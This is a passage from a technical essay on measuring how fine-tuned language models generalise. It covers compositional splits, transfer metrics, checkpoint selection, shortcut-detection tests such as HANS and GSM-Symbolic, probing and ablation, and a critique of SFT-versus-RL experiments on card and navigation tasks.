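Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training data and qₖ is its share in the test data. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the training and test data have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the training and test data alike, and to 0.1 for compounds, so that whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. If two compounds each make up half of the test data, the compound divergence is 0.13 when they make up 99% and 1% of the training data, and 0.46 when the rarer one is missing from training.

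A search procedure then looked for splits with the greatest compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. It produced three splits, with compound divergences of about 0.7. Splitting CFQ by query pattern, with all names masked, gave a compound divergence of only 0.008, compared with zero for a random split. CFQ has nearly 35,000 patterns, so the smaller combinations inside a held-out pattern probably also appeared in patterns that remained in training.

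Three kinds of neural network, each trained on about 96,000 examples, scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on the random split. On the high-divergence splits, they averaged between 14.9% and 18.9%. Their most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as one of two verbs joined by "and". Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11–22% for the difference in length between training and test examples.

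CFQ's questions are artificial, and the method needs a record of the rules that produced each one. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to questions from other sources by taking the atoms and compounds from the target query alone. In a geography query, "longest" and "river" would be atoms, and "longest river" would be a compound. The paper finds that these splits can be much harder than template splits.

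### Measuring transfer

Once a benchmark has in-domain and out-of-domain parts, researchers still have to turn the scores into a measure of generalisation. Suppose a base model scores 40% in-domain and 50% out-of-domain. After SFT it scores 80% and 45%, and after RL it scores 70% and 55%. The simplest measure is the change against the base model:

change = OOD accuracy after training − OOD accuracy of the base model

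This gives −5 points for SFT and +5 for RL. It shows whether training helped or harmed the model on the new data, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned in-domain. A model that training barely changed would score close to zero.

Another common measure is the gap:

gap = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

The gap is 35 points for SFT, 15 for RL and −10 for the base model, so ranking by gap would put the base model first. The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse in-domain. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The first model has the smaller gap even though it is less accurate on both tests.

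Their solution is to ask how a model compares with ordinary models of the same in-domain accuracy. They call this effective robustness:

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

The function β gives the out-of-domain accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given in-domain accuracy. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues tested 78 standard image classifiers in and out of domain, converted each accuracy x to log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), and fitted a straight line relating the two. If out-of-domain log-odds on that line were 0.5 lower than in-domain log-odds, an ordinary model at 80% would drop to 70.8%, and one at 90% to 84.5%. The two models in the example would then have effective robustness of +4.2 and −8.5 points.

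A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on shifted data. The 204 classifiers in the full study included some trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to an image. On a shifted test with neighbouring video frames, these averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness. But those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the plain change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness, and regard a method as useful only if both measures are positive.

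The measure also needs enough ordinary models to establish β. One SFT model and one RL model aren't enough, although checkpoints saved throughout several ordinary runs might be. A straight line also doesn't always fit. On a test set containing only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, models below that network's standard accuracy did little better than chance, while accuracy climbed steeply among models above it.

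Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a ratio to measure how far gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. For each benchmark, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, and then they average these relative gains within a group of benchmarks. The transferability index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

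In the example above, with mathematics as the in-domain subject, SFT has relative gains of +100% in-domain and −10% out-of-domain, which gives an index of −10. RL has gains of +75% and +10%, which gives an index of +13.

The index becomes unstable when the gain in mathematics is small. Suppose the out-of-domain score again rises from 50% to 55%. If the mathematics score rises from 40% to 40.4%, the index is 1,000. If it slips to 39.6% instead, the index is −1,000, even though the out-of-domain gain is the same. And if the mathematics score falls by 1% and the out-of-domain score by 10%, the index is +1,000, which would count as positive transfer under Huan and colleagues' rule because it is above zero.

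Their own results include a milder case. They trained one SFT model on solutions with long reasoning and another on solutions without it. On tasks that need little reasoning, the first model's scores fell by an average of 65% relative to the base model and the second's by 45%. Yet the second model looks six times worse on the index, at −250.2 against −41.2, because its loss was divided by a gain in mathematics of only 18%, while the first model had gained 157%.

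Relative gains also give great weight to benchmarks on which the base model scored poorly. The second model's index on reasoning tasks outside mathematics was +741.5, but it would be about −25 without one planning benchmark, on which the model's score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. The printed indices for the other two models on these tasks are +68.6 for SFT with long reasoning and +79.6 for RL, but the formula and the published scores give about 86 and 84. Changes in points on each benchmark are a better basis for comparing methods.

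### Seeds, splits and checkpoints

Whatever measure is used, a comparison based on one run is unreliable because the result may be luck. Models that agree in-domain can differ elsewhere, as those of D'Amour and colleagues did. Keysers and colleagues ran each experiment five times, but their results also varied with the choice of test examples. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first of the three high-divergence splits, but their averages across all three were below 19%, so the other two splits must have been far harder.

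Template splits make this problem worse because a model's results on questions from the same template can be correlated. In the example with 50 templates, the test set has 200 questions but only 10 templates. For a model at 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 3.5 points if results on all 200 questions were independent. If the model got either all or none of each template's questions right, there would be only 10 independent results, and the standard error would be 16 points. Repeating the experiment with different templates held out would show how much the score depends on the choice of templates.

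Choosing a checkpoint by its test score is another source of error. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints during training, all with a true out-of-domain accuracy of 50%, and the test measures each with an independent error of 2 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will average 53.7%. For an equally good method with only five checkpoints, the highest will average 52.3%, so the first method will appear 1.4 points better. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) similarly argues that when researchers tune on the test domain, methods with more settings and training tricks have more freedom to fit it. RL usually has more settings than SFT, including the number of rollouts and the strength of the KL penalty.

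Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem with image classifiers that train on several domains and face a new one in the test. They compared three ways of choosing a model:

- by its accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains;
- by leaving out each training domain in turn, testing on it and averaging the results;
- by its accuracy on examples from the test domain.

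They do not consider the last a valid way to compare methods, because it uses data the model is not supposed to have. They labelled any results obtained this way, and for those results they allowed each method 20 settings and used only the final checkpoint of each run. They repeated the entire study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that a lucky search would not be mistaken for a better method.

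Under these conditions, ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new domains. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy, while the best earlier result was 84.5%. Part of this difference may come from the network, since much of the earlier work had used a smaller one. A careless baseline can make any new method look good. For example, RL could look better than SFT because the RL run was carefully tuned and the SFT run used default settings.

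*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints with high accuracy on held-out training-domain data often did badly on the test domain. It attributes this to shortcuts that work on both the training and the validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) selects models by in-domain accuracy to avoid leaks from the test domain, but questions whether this is the best criterion.

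One compromise is to validate on a third group of domains. *Spider* sets aside 20 databases for validation and 40 others for testing, and GrailQA uses five subject areas for validation and ten for testing. Keysers and colleagues argue that tuning on data with the same kind of shift as the test shows how well a network can adapt to that particular shift, not how it would handle an unknown one, so they tuned on a random split. The better policy depends on whether the developers will know the kind of shift in advance, but SFT and RL should follow the same policy in either case.

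### Separating kinds of error

A wrong score does not always mean a wrong answer. As in Chu and colleagues' failed RL runs, the scoring program may be unable to find an answer in what the model wrote. Accuracy is really a product:

accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

If half of a base model's answers are readable and 80% of those are correct, it scores 40%. Training that makes 90% of its answers readable raises the score to 72%, even if accuracy among readable answers stays at 80%. A user may value that improvement, but it is not evidence of better reasoning. Out-of-domain, a score can also fall without any loss of reasoning ability, because the model keeps using the format of its training data on a test that expects another. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the simplest networks mostly produced SQL with grammatical errors, which is a different failure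 from choosing the wrong column in a valid query.

Counting unreadable answers separately makes the difference visible, but accuracy among the readable answers can mislead. Training may produce readable answers to hard questions where the base model's answers were unreadable, which would lower this accuracy without any loss of skill. Prompting the base model with a few examples of the required format gives a fairer baseline.

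An average can also hide old skills that a model lost behind new ones that it gained. On a test of 100 questions, suppose SFT leads the model to solve 25 that the base model got wrong and to fail 20 that it got right. RL gains 6 and loses 1. Both models are 5 points better than the base model, but anyone who relied on the old skills would notice the difference. Comparing answers question by question reveals it:

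change in correct answers = newly correct − newly wrong

Some questions will switch by chance if the model samples its answers. Running the base model twice shows how many switches to expect without any training.

### Data the base model may have seen

The networks that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues trained in 2018 had never seen the held-out queries, but a language model fine-tuned today may have seen them during pretraining, because the datasets are public. A model could also know one of *Spider*'s schemas without having seen the benchmark's questions, because many of the databases came from SQL tutorials, textbooks and Wikipedia tables.

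The same caution applies to the term "zero-shot" in GrailQA. A relation may be absent from the fine-tuning data even though the pretraining data included a lot of text about the subject. A model can legitimately use that general knowledge, which pretraining is meant to provide, but a score on the zero-shot split can't show whether the model did so or recalled a particular test question and its answer.

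When SFT and RL start from the same checkpoint, they share any earlier exposure to the test data, so a comparison between them is fairer than a claim about either one alone. The comparison could still be biased, because one method may bring out memorised answers more readily than the other. Writing new questions about a database built after the model's pretraining would reduce this risk. Renaming the tables and columns of an old database takes less work, but the model might still match the questions to memorised answers.

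## Detecting a shortcut in a trained model

A model can score low on a held-out test for many reasons. It may rely on a shortcut, the questions may be harder than those in training, or the scoring program may have missed correct answers. To identify a shortcut, researchers need a result that the other causes can't explain. They use five kinds of test, each of which needs more preparation or access than the one above it in the table.

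| Test | What the tester needs | Result that suggests a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Partial input | The training data | A model that never sees the decisive part of the question beats guessing |
| Conflict | A suspected cue, and items on which it gives the wrong answer | High accuracy where cue and rule agree, and accuracy far below chance where they disagree |
| Perturbation | Questions with names, numbers or conditions that can be changed | Accuracy falls although the method of solution is the same, or the model solves the old question |
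| Consistency | A program that makes near-copies of training questions | The model solves training questions but not their near-copies |
| Internal | The model's weights and activations | Removing the cue inside the model changes its answers |

### Removing the decisive part of the input

In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. This should be impossible to tell without the premise, so a model trained on hypotheses alone should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

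Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset based on photograph captions, it scored 67.0%, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, it scored 53.9% against 35.4%. Negation was only one of several cues. Workers often made a hypothesis uncertain by adding a reason or purpose, which also made it longer, so half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral. The word "cat" signalled contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

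Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and equally well on the other four. On SPR, a dataset generated by a program from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. It scored 85.3% on ADD-1, but always guessing the most common label does equally well there, so a high score means little without that comparison.

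General knowledge can produce the same result as a shortcut. One hypothesis in these datasets states that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a model that knows this might reasonably guess that a science text supports it. To check, researchers can look at which words predict the labels. Poliak and colleagues compute

p(label | word) = number of hypotheses with that word and label / number of hypotheses with that word

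If 38 of the 40 hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, the value is 0.95. General knowledge might explain a high value for "chromosomes" but not for "cat".

A partial-input test gives more information about the dataset than about any model trained on the full questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut as existing only when a model bases its decisions on the irrelevant correlation. Gururangan and colleagues tested three models that read both sentences, and divided the test questions by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had answered them correctly. On SNLI, the best of the three scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap is consistent with a shortcut, but the second group may also contain more questions that are difficult or ambiguous. Human answers to both groups would help distinguish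 these explanations.

A model trained on complete pairs can also be tested with the premise hidden, but a low score doesn't seem enough to rule out a shortcut. The model has never seen a missing premise, so it may give every such example the same label, yet still rely on "never" when a premise is present. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) ran this test on BERT, which scored 35.5%, about what it would get by always choosing the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that BERT does not exploit the cues, but Sagawa and colleagues found that BERT had low accuracy on examples that broke the negation pattern, which suggests that it does.

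A model can also appear to rely on a shortcut when the test is simply hard. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the model RoBERTa scored 43.3% on one difficult test set with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The paper concludes that the low scores came from the difficulty of the test. Such scores could also come from ignoring the premises or from poor training data, but RoBERTa trained on the same 163,000 examples scored about 86% on the MultiNLI test, as well as BERT had done with 943,000.

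The method is easy to apply to fine-tuning data. In the card game, a researcher could delete the sentence that sets the value of the jack and train a second model. The second model would presumably score as well as the first, because the value never changed, which would show that a model doesn't need to read the sentence to do well on the data. For text-to-SQL, the researcher would delete the schema.

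### Questions on which cue and rule disagree

A hypothesis-only model can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences, such as how many words they share. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for three cues of this kind. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support the rule that a premise implies any sentence made from its words, and only 261 contradict it.

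HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The cue predicts that the hypothesis follows from the premise, which is true for half of the pairs. The table gives the accuracy on HANS of BERT, which was trained on MultiNLI and scored 84% on it. Guessing would score 50% in every cell.

| Cue | What a model using it assumes | Example where it fails | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
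| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise implies every complete phrase or clause in it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

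The difference between the two columns reveals a systematic error, since a model that merely found the questions too hard should score about 50% in both. The average of all six scores is 55%, which on its own would look like guessing. Rescoring card-game answers by the old rule detects a systematic error in the same way, because the cue predicts a particular wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the questions were fair. They chose only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the training data in the required constructions. Because it was often unclear whether a false hypothesis was neutral or contradictory, they accepted either label. Three linguists scored 97%. Crowdworkers who passed simple control questions found the test difficult and scored 76%. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether the cue was right (75%) or wrong (77%), so they did not make BERT's mistake of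 following it.

A model could also produce this pattern without attending to overlap, by answering "follows" to any odd, template-like sentence, because every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise. Testing the model on pairs in the same style, but with new words in the hypothesis, would distinguish the two explanations.

Low scores could also mean that the network was unable to learn the distinction. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%, and BERT then scored 100% in all six cells. To test whether BERT had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT scored 0% on the left-out passive sentences, but 97% on left-out sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not imply that the doctors saw the manager.

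### Changing names, numbers or one condition

Perturbation tests don't require a guess about which cue the model uses. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates. They filled each template with 50 combinations of names and numbers, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. Accuracy fell more when the researchers changed the numbers than when they changed only the names.

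The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Where it was larger, the researchers suggest that the original questions had leaked into the training data. Those models would then be recalling particular questions, not necessarily using a shortcut that works on new ones. Harder arithmetic could also lower the scores, so Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that the models still calculated accurately within it.

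Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread between test sets as evidence of fragile reasoning. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But if a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score on a set of 100 questions is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets will differ by about 16 points on average. Such a model is unreliable, as they argue, but ordinary slips could produce the spread as easily as a shortcut could.

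GSM-Symbolic tests for shortcuts by adding irrelevant remarks to maths word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added remark is that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks of this kind reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%. Subtracting the five is consistent with a shortcut in which the model turns every number into an operation.

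A cooperative reader might also assume that the remark is there for a reason. To make the task clearer, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved questions with similar remarks in the prompt, and in each solution the remark made no difference. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This makes it less likely that ambiguity explains the errors, although small models may be poor at learning from examples in a prompt. Testing people on the same questions would be a better control.

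*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each problem, changing as little text as possible. The simple variant has a new answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard variant needs a different method.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
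|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, shows the clearest sign of memorisation. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After a simple change to the training problems, its score on them fell to 7.3%. Greater difficulty can't easily explain that fall, because the same method still solved the problems and other models' scores fell far less.

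The drop on hard variants is much weaker evidence, since those problems are harder by design. Huang and colleagues therefore read individual wrong solutions. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both of the others. The correct answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

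The researchers examined 20 wrong answers from each model and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to this kind of memorisation. These samples are too small to rank the two models. A stronger control would compare each hard variant with an equally difficult problem that doesn't resemble a well-known one.

Errors in the answer key or parser can also make a model appear to fail when it answered correctly. Huang and colleagues rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the key, and their scoring program recognised equivalent forms of an expression. Mirzadeh and colleagues manually reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved.

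The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Some progress was already visible. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which changing the numbers cut the scores of an older group of models by 58–80% in relative terms. Of the 18 models they tested, only MetaMath-13B lost that much after a simple change. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes later benchmarks, including one with six levels of numerical change and another that alters a key condition in simple reasoning problems. Models tended to answer these altered reasoning problems by reciting a familiar solution.

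### Scoring consistency

Perturbing one question at a time also gives a measure for a whole training set. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one. The only solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead says that both are knights, the only solution is that both are. A program made such changes, and a solver checked that each new puzzle had exactly one solution, different from the old one.

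The memorisation score combines accuracy with the consistency ratio, which is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

If a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles and still solves 400 of those 900 after they are changed, its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 0.444. Its score is 0.5 because it solved half of all the puzzles only in their original form. A model that solves nothing and a model that reasons perfectly both score zero, so the score has to be reported with the accuracy.

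Xie and colleagues ran SFT on Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles of a given size. The memorisation score rose to about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. But the models also improved on new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than the training puzzles. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, after training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps.

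Both trends are possible at once because the score depends on accuracy. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of its training puzzles but fails on 80% of those when they are changed, which gives a score of 0.32. Later it solves 95% and fails on only 55% of those when they are changed. The score has risen to 0.52, even though the model now solves 43% of the puzzles consistently, up from 8%. A rising memorisation score therefore does not mean that the model has stopped learning the task during SFT.

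The score can also be high without any memorisation. A model with a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, old or new, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Computing the score on test puzzles as well controls for this. Xie and colleagues did so and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles, a difference that points to memorisation.

The highest scores, about 0.8 for Llama3-8B, came from puzzles in which the prompt said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy on these puzzles was almost zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. Fine-tuning may also have taught them to ignore a definition that never varied, as in the card game, or made them worse at following instructions in general. Testing the base model on the same puzzles would help separate these causes. GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of ordinary two-person puzzles before fine-tuning, so it already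 had some ability that fine-tuning could have weakened. Giving the fine-tuned model an unrelated instruction, such as to list the names in reverse order, would show whether it had become worse at following instructions in general.

Long answers caused another false alarm. After training on eight-person puzzles with reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini did worse on two-person puzzles because it sometimes looped through assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion. The scoring program searched the conclusion for names and roles, so it marked these answers wrong. Counting them separately, as with other unreadable answers, controls for this.

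### Looking inside the model

The tests so far infer a shortcut from a model's answers, but researchers with access to the model itself can look for the cue more directly. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer, for example from how strongly the answer's probability responds to a small change in the numbers that represent a word. If the sentence that gives the jack's value contributed almost nothing by this estimate, the model would probably be ignoring it. But these estimates can be inaccurate, and a word may contribute a lot for a legitimate reason. A natural check is to change the word and see whether the answer changes.

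Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on answers alone, then combined puzzles with 200 correct and 200 incorrect statements about a character's role. They trained a probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of statement apart. Accuracy was nearly perfect around the 14th and 15th layers and much lower in the base model. The researchers take this as evidence that the fine-tuned model had learned to distinguish true from false statements, which it would need for the intended solution.

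However, the reported accuracy is for the same 400 statements that the probe was trained on. Llama3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and in so many dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 400 points, whatever their labels. The lower result for the base model suggests that the finding isn't purely an artefact. A proper test would use new statements, and a second probe trained on random labels would show how accurate a probe can be just by fitting noise.

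Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, yet on HANS it always predicted that a sentence such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor".

Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which training puzzles the fine-tuned Llama3-8B would still solve after a change. They report the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen puzzle the model still solves above one it no longer solves, which is 0.5 for guessing. For three-person puzzles, a classifier that used the text reached 0.627, and one that used activations reached 0.70. The activations carry some information about whether the model has memorised a puzzle, but not enough to classify individual puzzles reliably.

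To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers can remove it, which they call ablation. The idea is older than machine learning. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, could no longer answer when he couldn't see the face of the person asking. In a language model, a feature often corresponds roughly to a direction v in the activations h. With v scaled to length one, the ablated activations are

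h′ = h − (h · v) v

If removing the feature makes the model's answers follow the intended rule on conflict items, the feature was part of a shortcut. If removing it only lowers accuracy, the cause may be general damage to the model, so researchers should also remove random directions and compare the effects.

Ablation can also miss a cue that the model uses. Suppose the cue and the real evidence are each 0 or 1, and the model's confidence in "yes" is their sum, capped at 1. When both are present, removing the cue leaves confidence at 1, so the cue seems irrelevant. But on a conflict item with the cue and no real evidence, removing the cue lowers confidence from 1 to 0. Ablation therefore works best on conflict items, or with the other evidence removed as well.

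### Cues that nobody tested

A model can pass every test its developers thought of and still rely on a cue they missed. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored 100% on HANS after training on the HANS-like examples. The researchers then tested it on sentences that compare two things, from a dataset built by other people. Where word overlap suggested the wrong answer, BERT scored 73% on short sentences but only 33% on long ones, still below chance. Xie and colleagues likewise leave open whether their fine-tuned models learned unknown rules that solve only some of the puzzles.

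No finite set of tests can rule out every shortcut, but the risk of missing one is lower if people who did not design the training data write the tests and keep looking for failures after the model passes. *Adversarial NLI* took this approach by having annotators look for examples that a trained model would get wrong.

Developers can also estimate an upper limit on how often unknown cues cause failures, without identifying the cues. They draw a random sample of the questions that the model will face in use and check its answers. A model that fails on 1% of such questions has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting 300 in a row right. A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore good evidence that the total failure rate, from shortcuts and all other causes, is below about 1%. This limit applies only to the population of questions sampled, so if a company samples questions about its present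 database and later renames the columns, it will have to draw a new sample.

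## When the rules of a task change

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from tests in which the rules of a task changed. In January 2025, Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under one rule, put a different rule in the prompt and measured how well the model followed it. They used the card game and a navigation task called V-IRL, each in a text-only version and a version with images.

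### The two-rule experiment

In V-IRL, the model follows directions along real city streets and chooses an action at every step. A direction might read "turn left to face east". During training, on 1,000 routes in New York, the model had to name turns by compass point, so the correct action was "east". In the test, the prompt allowed only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right", so the correct action was "left". In the card game, J, Q and K all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them.

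One copy of an SFT checkpoint received more SFT on the training rule, and another received RL. The SFT data had one ideal answer per prompt. In RL, the model could try again after a mistake. A checking program reported the error, and the next prompt included the failed answer and the report. The reward in the card game was +5 for a correct formula, −1 for a legal formula with the wrong total, −2 for a formula with numbers that weren't on the cards, and −3 for any other illegal formula. In the test, both models had up to five attempts at each hand and needed only one success.

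Both copies used the same amount of computation, but they didn't train on the same number of tokens. Training on one token takes about 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and processing one while sampling answers takes about 2N. Chu and colleagues estimated that RL in the card game processed about six tokens in sampling for each token it trained on, so it used 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N operations per training token. With the same computation, the SFT copy could train on about three times as many tokens after the shared start, which gave it more time to specialise in the old rule.

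| Test | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new action names | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new action names | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, trained on black suits, tested on red | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, trained in New York, tested in cities worldwide | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

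In every test, RL improved the model that both methods started from, and more SFT made it worse. But the gain from RL was small in the card game with new values. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the text version of this test in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. Nearly all their out-of-domain scores are multiples of 1/234, so they presumably tested 234 hands. If Chu and colleagues used the same number, the model solved 27 hands at the start, 35 after RL and 8 after more SFT. The first two scores would each have a standard error of a little over 2 percentage points, so chance could explain the gain from RL but is unlikely to explain the drop from SFT.

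The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation may be mostly due to the model using the wrong words for directions, rather than a complete loss of ability. Chu and colleagues print a failed example in which the directions say to turn right to face northwest. The prompt allows "right", but the model answers "northwest". They note that this kind of failure became more frequent as SFT continued. Two wrong answers at a step end the route, and the printed routes begin with a turn. A model that always named compass points would therefore fail at the first step and score close to zero, even if it could still find its way.

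The navigation scores for new action names are also per-step accuracies. If errors were independent, a model would complete about 42% of ten-step routes at 91.8% accuracy per step, and almost none at 45.0%. Chu and colleagues report that neither method completed more than 1% of routes in the image version of this test.

The tests with new suits and new cities changed the task's appearance but kept its rule. The city benchmark has only 18 routes, and the scores correspond to 3 completed routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after more SFT. The gain of 11 routes after RL is hard to attribute to chance, and it put the model well above the best earlier result of 44.0%.

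When the cards were shown as images, SFT struggled even with the training task. Chu and colleagues ran ten more SFT experiments with different learning rates and different parts of the network frozen, but in-domain success never rose much above 30%. The low out-of-domain scores therefore reflect a failure to learn the task as well as a failure to transfer. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT concentrated on the reasoning tokens, which outnumber the tokens that name the cards. RL improved the model's card recognition, which they describe as a by-product. But their reward subtracted 1.5 points whenever the model misread a card, so RL also trained recognition directly.

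### Where the RL advantage ran out

RL failed both without any initial SFT and after too much of it. In the image version of navigation, Chu and colleagues started one RL run from a checkpoint that had undergone so much SFT that fewer than 1% of its steps were correct under the new action names. RL did not restore its accuracy. This is not very surprising, since the RL run used the old action names and never rewarded the model for answering "left".

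The gain also grew with the number of attempts allowed. Chu and colleagues repeated the RL experiment on text cards with different limits on attempts and the same compute budget. Out-of-domain success rose by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. They conclude that repeated checking is a key to generalisation in RL.

A simpler explanation is that extra attempts magnify a small improvement. If attempts were independent, the rise from 11.5% to 15.0% with five attempts would correspond to a rise from 2.4% to 3.2% in the chance of success on each attempt. That improvement would give gains of 0.8 percentage points with one attempt, 2.2 with three, 3.5 with five and 6.1 with ten. These figures are close to the measured ones, although real attempts are not independent because the model sees its earlier mistakes. RL therefore need not have taught the model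 to make better use of feedback to produce these results. With only one attempt, the measured gain under the new rule was about half a percentage point.

The prompts may have contributed to the low scores. In the printed examples of the new card rule, J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but still count as 10 in the description of the answer format. This may be a misprint in the paper. If the real test prompts contained the contradiction, it would have made the new rule harder for both copies to follow. It can't fully explain SFT's failure, because Lin and colleagues still saw the collapse when they used a template that inserts the same rule in both places.

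### The effect of stopping SFT earlier

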